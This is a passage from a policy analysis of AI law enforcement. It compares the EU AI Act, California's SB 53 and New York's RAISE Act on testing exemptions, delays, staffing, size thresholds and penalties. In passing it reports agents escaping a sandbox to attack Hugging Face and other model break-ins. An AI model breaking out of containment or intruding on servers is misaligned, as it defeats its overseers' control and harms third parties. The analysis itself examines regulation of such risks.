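The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover such testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping. He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to call an escaped agent a product that its developer had put into service.

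The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. That definition fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the sandbox.

The Commission has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", adding that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a lab.

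The lifecycle argument seems to me the better of the two for a model that the developer later releases, because a company cannot sensibly wait until launch day to assess a model's risks. It works less well for a model that never leaves the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, gives this argument some support. It excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service the company provides and do not affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model to help build its next commercial one might not qualify for this exclusion.

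The lab-escape argument is attractive as policy, but the text gives it little support, because the Act's application depends on whether a company has put a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, made the same point to Soares when he called the Act "product legislation". Other laws, such as those on computer crime, cover what the model did to somebody else's server.

If the official's statement really is the policy, it is also an odd form of non-enforcement, because the AI Office would leave a lab alone while it ran dangerous tests and step in only after an agent had escaped, when it was too late to enforce the duty to prevent that. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators could instead check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their promises under the code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. They could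 also specify the safeguards they expect, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

### Postponing the law itself

The Act's separate rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It argued that companies could not comply properly without technical standards, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal made the new start date depend on when those standards were ready. The version that became law in July 2026 sets fixed dates instead.

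| Rules | Original start | Start now | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
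| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The duty and the penalty start together in every row except the first, where the duty applied for a year without a penalty.

A firm that sells a hiring tool in early 2027 without the AI Act's safeguards is not breaking the Act, so no later Commission can punish it for doing so. In the TikTok case, by contrast, the ban stayed in force while the president put off enforcing it. The European Parliament and the member states had to vote for the EU's delay, and member states' objections are on record.

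Delay by legislation still harms job applicants, who will wait 16 months longer for protections the EU had promised them. It is also unfair to companies that prepared on time, because they paid for compliance early and got nothing for it, while those that put it off guessed right.

### Late governments and a small office

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and on AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities enforce most of the rest, and many governments were late in setting them up. Each member state had to designate its authorities, including a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

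Some governments asked for a grace period of their own. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported further consideration of a German suggestion to either extend that deadline or introduce a standstill period before the Commission could take governments that missed it to court.

The Commission has staffing problems too. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit holding the new powers had 36 people, or about one for each company that received a request the following month. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The EU is expanding the office, according to Fortune, and the office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. But evaluating frontier models takes specialized skills, and the companies it supervises can pay far more for people who have them.

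### Building compliance or teaching firms to wait

The case for a gradual start is that nobody knew in 2025 what good compliance looked like, because the code was new and the regulator was still hiring. A company that expects a conversation rather than a fine may also send its engineers instead of its lawyers, and the regulator learns more from engineers. Mätzler, who saw this from the companies' side, calls the supervision before August "very cooperative".

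Critics reply that companies will take advantage of a year's grace. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, several civil society groups published an open letter urging EU leaders to use enforcement measures up to and including fines, and to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

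The first months give the critics somewhat more support, mainly because of the training-data summaries. Writing a summary requires no new science, only filling in a template the Commission published, and the duty had been in force for a year. Yet many companies had published little or nothing, and the Commission had to write to more than 30 of them about copyright. Some may have had a lawful excuse, since models released before August 2025 do not need a summary until 2027, but that can hardly explain why some companies also left the Commission's informal questions unanswered.

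The gradual approach did better on what large developers were willing to do anyway. Most of them signed the code, and they talked to the AI Office. I consider the incident reports a mixed result, because OpenAI reported the wiki but, by the Commission's own account, not RubyGems.

Four months is a short time, and the Commission may have been patient partly because it did not want a fight with Washington. The Trump administration has attacked EU digital rules, and the Commission wants its help with a global agreement on AI. But the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, during that dispute, so fear of Washington cannot fully explain its patience. The replies from the companies that got the August letters would be better evidence. If most of them have now published their summaries, a formal request was probably enough, and the Commission could have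 had the same result a year earlier if the Act had let it make one.

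## How the same rules fall on large and small developers

The European Commission sent its August requests to more than 30 companies, far more than the handful that train the most advanced models, so some small developers probably received one. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them harder than the title suggests. A company of forty people has to find the same documents as one with thousands of employees. AI laws try to allow for this by giving small companies fewer duties, but they measure size in different ways. Size may also affect whether a regulator pursues a company and whether the company can afford to fight.

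### Who counts as large

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer, and one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer. According to the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the computing total includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), and the revenue total includes affiliates under common control.

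Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes they made to address opposition. It spared companies with revenue between those amounts from writing and following a safety framework. These companies still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each release, but that report covers little more than the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses.

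SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a dangerous incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. The attorney general could still try to use the Unfair Competition Law, but its penalty of $2,500 per violation would do little to deter a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. If a company like that crossed the computing threshold and kept its model in-house, SB 53 would not require it to publish a release report or assess the model's risks.

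The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a better measure. According to JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles, it counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill also covered some "distilled" models, which developers train on a larger model's output to get similar abilities more cheaply, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

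Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's, according to Davis Polk. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended definition of a frontier model uses the 10^26 threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a cheap distilled model would seem to fall outside it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

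The EU ignores revenue when assigning duties. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission can also decide that a model below the AI Act's 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, lists the criteria for that decision, including the model's autonomy, its test results and its reach, which the act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access. California's SB 53 has no comparable provision, so only the legislature can extend it to a small company's model that turns out to be dangerous.

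| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for any duties | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^23 operations |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
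| Can a small developer face it? | No | Apparently not | Yes |

Many small firms modify someone else's large model instead of training their own. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a firm takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields. The threshold sensibly spares a business that adapts a model to answer customers' emails. It also spares people who make a model more dangerous, because that can be very cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. SB 53 leaves the same gap, because it treats a firm as a frontier developer only if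 the firm itself used the 10^26 operations.

### Whom regulators pursue

One common prediction is that large firms will face most of the cases, because regulators can find them easily, a single case against one protects many customers, and a large firm can pay. Another is that large firms negotiate, appeal and obtain letters like those Bondi sent to Apple and Google, while small firms settle or close, as TIKD did before Florida's supreme court ruled. Both could be true, since officials could pursue large firms more often and those firms could still fare better afterwards.

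The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from securities enforcement. For *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (2009), the law professor Stavros Gadinis collected every case that the SEC brought in 1998, 2005, 2006 and early 2007 against broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and themselves. He compared defendants from large, listed firms with those from smaller ones, controlling for the type of violation and the harm to investors.

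Defendants from large firms did better at each step. *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis, 2012) reports that 40 percent of actions involving large firms targeted only the company, compared with 10 percent for smaller firms, so the people responsible at large firms more often escaped. For similar violations and harm, the SEC was also more likely to bring cases involving large firms before its own administrative judges than in court. Defendants who lost in court were more often banned from the industry. Among employees the SEC pursued, about 44 percent of those at large firms had to go to court, compared with 73 percent of those at small firms. Even in administrative cases, 25 percent of small-firm defendants received permanent bans, compared with 5 percent of large-firm defendants.

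These differences are large, and controlling for violation and harm rules out the simplest explanation, that small firms behaved worse. It may be harder to prove which employee was at fault in a large firm, and a regulator may settle sooner when the other side has better lawyers. Gadinis also found tentative support for another explanation, that SEC officials favoured firms that might later hire them. His sample includes only cases the SEC brought, so it cannot show whether large firms were more or less likely to face one. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports that executives of small brokerages have long complained that the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, targets them because they cannot fight back, but such complaints are weak evidence that it does.

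The largest public record of whom officials choose to penalize is the list of fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which national authorities have enforced since 2018. CMS, a law firm that tracks these fines, had counted €6.11 billion by 2026. The average was €2.28 million, which implies about 2,700 fines, but a few very large ones raise that average. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 accounts for about a fifth of the total. Nearly all of the ten largest fines fell on technology and social media companies, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025).

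*A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) reports that about 60 percent of some 2,000 fines recorded by July 2023 were below €10,000, and that Spain was especially active, often fining minor violations. In an early sample, *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) found that most fines were between about €400 and €163,000.

Large companies thus pay most of the money, but other organisations probably account for most of the cases. Europe has millions of small businesses and only a few companies like Meta, so any one small business is very unlikely to be fined, and the number of cases doesn't show that regulators target small firms. Small fines can also go to large companies, such as Vodafone's Spanish subsidiary, which has received dozens of fines. Saemann, Theis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows*, used summaries of 856 fines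 to sort them by what had gone wrong and found a mixture of technical and organisational failures. Properly testing the first prediction would also require each recipient's turnover and some estimate of how many violations went unpunished, which these studies lack.

The GDPR record also gives some support to the second prediction. According to ComplyDog, which sells compliance software, regulators have collected very little of the money from the largest fines, because companies appealed most of them and a fine in Ireland is not payable until a court confirms it. A shop fined €2,000 probably pays without appealing.

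In early AI cases, the size of the developer targeted seems to depend on the enforcer. The FTC brought its cases against small companies such as DoNotPay, Rytr and Workado, and Rytr spent a year under an order that the agency later decided it should never have issued. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI. xAI won a temporary promise of non-enforcement by suing Colorado. A start-up could have asked for the same promise, but would have needed lawyers able to bring a constitutional case.

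### What the same fine costs

The maximum penalties look very different as a share of revenue. For the EU column, the table below uses the same numbers in euros.

| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum, one violation | Share of revenue | EU maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | | €15 million | 150% |
| 100 million | None | | €15 million | 15% |
| Just over 500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | €15 million | 3% |
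| 20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | €600 million | 3% |

SB 53 exempts small companies, but its fine is trivial for the largest ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If skipping a risk assessment let it release a model a week early, and the extra profit were 1 percent of a week's revenue, it would gain about $3.8 million. It would still profit even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. Concern for its reputation and the threat of lawsuits under other laws probably do more to make such a company comply.

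The EU has the opposite problem. Its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, and €15 million is more than a company with €10 million of turnover takes in all year. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, small companies face the lower of the two figures for some violations, such as selling an unsafe hiring tool, so that company's ceiling would be €300,000. In July 2026 the EU extended this protection to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. But the European Commission's *Article 101*, which covers general-purpose models, has no such exception, so the same company would face a ceiling fifty times higher if it trained one of those models.

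The Commission is unlikely to bankrupt a start-up over missing paperwork. It must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them. Still, a founder deciding whether to train a model in Europe can rely only on the Commission's good sense, while the law itself limits the fine for the seller of a hiring tool.

A small company's lower chance of being caught can offset the difference. Suppose the Commission would fine a violation by the €20 billion company 10 percent of the time. At the maximum fine, the expected cost is €60 million, or 0.3 percent of turnover. The €10 million company would have the same expected loss relative to turnover if its chance of a fine were 0.2 percent, or one in 500. A chance that low is conceivable for a little-known company, since the Commission's unit had only 36 people in July. But it rises sharply once a whistleblower or a competitor complains.

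Legal costs explain why small companies settle. Suppose defending a case costs €2 million whatever the company's size, the Commission proposes a fine of 3 percent of turnover, and each company has an even chance of winning.

- The small company can pay €300,000 now. Fighting would cost it €2.15 million on average: €2 million for lawyers and a half chance of the fine.
- The large company can pay €600 million now. Fighting would cost it €302 million on average, so it should fight, and would do so even if its lawyers charged fifty times as much.

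A small company would lose money by defending itself even if it were certain to win. A winner in the EU's courts can recover some of its costs, but not what it spent during the Commission's investigation. The numbers in this example are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever legal costs are large compared with the fine. In California, the fixed fine makes litigation less attractive for everyone, but a large company may still fight because an order to change its testing could cost far more than $1 million.

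### Why "others did it too" rarely works as a defence

OpenAI complained that California had singled it out. A small developer could make the same complaint if a regulator ignored its larger rivals, but it would probably have no more success.

In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and had written to the government to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other men had not registered either, but the government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by someone else, a policy it called passive enforcement. Wayte argued that this punished protesters. The Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two, because a defendant must prove that the policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials intended that effect, not merely that they knew the policy would mostly catch outspoken men. Justice Powell wrote that courts are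 badly placed to second-guess how prosecutors judge the strength of a case or its value as a deterrent.

*Wayte* suggests that it is generally lawful for a regulator to start enforcement with companies that disclose their own failures, although this encourages other companies to keep quiet about theirs.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it harder to get evidence of selective prosecution. Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles pointed out that all 24 such cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991 involved Black defendants, and asked to see the prosecutors' records. The Court refused, eight to one, holding that defendants must first offer some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and had not. That evidence is often in the files the defendants are asking to see.

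OpenAI could meet this part of the test more easily than most defendants, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed break-ins by their own models. Proving an improper motive would be the hard part. The Constitution strongly protects against enforcement based on race or religion, or in retaliation for speech, but it doesn't give the same protection against enforcement based on a company's size or prominence. An official needs only a rational reason for going after the largest company first, such as the number of people it affects. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked the courts to put off an FTC order until its competitors were under similar orders. The Supreme Court held that the agency could decide the timing unless it patently abused its discretion.

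*Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the famous successful challenge to selective enforcement, shows how strong the evidence usually has to be. San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese owners while granting them to nearly all of about 80 others. Without figures like these, such a complaint is more useful in the press or before a legislature than in court.

### Open weights and foreign companies

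Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. The EU gives these open-weight developers lighter documentation duties, but according to PPC Land, it excludes models with systemic risk and models whose developers make money from access, for example by charging for commercial use. A small company that gives its model away therefore loses the exemption if it starts making money from the model.

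On paper, AI laws can cover foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 contains no limit based on a developer's location.

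Regulators have difficulty collecting fines from a company with no assets, staff or customers in their jurisdiction, so the fines have little force. Clearview AI, a small American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no office in the EU. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French privacy authorities each fined it €20 million, and France added €5.2 million the next year because it had not complied. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into holding the directors personally responsible, because the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour.

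Regulators can put pressure on intermediaries instead. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company gave inadequate answers about what personal data it collected and why, and said that EU law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful over its transfers of users' data to China, and asked the two companies to review the app. Both authorities acted over personal data rather than the danger of the model, and their actions affected only DeepSeek's own service. The model's weights stayed available to download, and other companies could run them on their own servers.

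Open-weight models are the hardest case for the powers that frontier AI laws rely on. The Commission can restrict a model or order a recall, but no company can recall files that thousands of people have copied. It could ask a site such as Hugging Face to take the model down, which would slow new users but not remove existing copies. Companies that only host someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so New York could not hold them to its safety duties in the developer's place. Regulators can act most effectively before an open-weight model is released, but that is also when they know least about it.

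No regulator has announced a penalty case against any developer, including open-weight and Chinese ones, under SB 53 or the AI Act's general-purpose model rules. The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that got its August letters, so Chinese developers may have been among them.

### Should small developers be exempt?

The strongest reason to exempt small developers is that compliance has fixed costs. Writing a framework, testing against it and paying for outside evaluators costs about as much for a company with ten million users as for one with ten thousand, so a uniform rule would favour companies that can already afford to comply. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states the aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a letter supporting the bill, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued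 that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models. Regulators also have few staff, and spending time on fifty start-ups would leave them less time for OpenAI.

Opponents of a revenue test argue that a company's revenue does not show how dangerous its models are. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The expert group he then appointed cited DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. The group advised against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, but Newsom signed a law with a revenue threshold a year after the veto.

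Trade groups for the technology industry used the same argument against SB 53, asking legislators to regulate "model risk, not developer size". Some of their members would bear the bill's costs, so the groups had an interest in spreading those costs or stopping the bill. But DeepSeek's R1 is a good example, since the committee's own analysis listed it as a frontier model. Outside estimates put the training of R1's base model at about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold and below the EU's presumption of systemic risk. By that estimate, R1 was outside the bill because of its computing total, regardless of DeepSeek's revenue.

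The expert group also worried that a size test would cover large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this by requiring both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But requiring both makes it easier for a dangerous developer to escape the heaviest duties, because falling below either threshold is enough.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but it exempts smaller developers from the fine for failing to report. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who should write long documents, but a poor way to decide who should face a penalty for hiding a loss of control, because reporting one is inexpensive and the danger to outsiders doesn't depend on the developer's sales. Extending the fine to smaller developers for incident reports alone would add almost nothing to a start-up's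 costs.

Moving the thresholds towards capability would be harder. California's Department of Technology can recommend that change in its yearly review, but under SB 53 it must also favor definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Revenue and planned computing meet those criteria much better than capability does, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.
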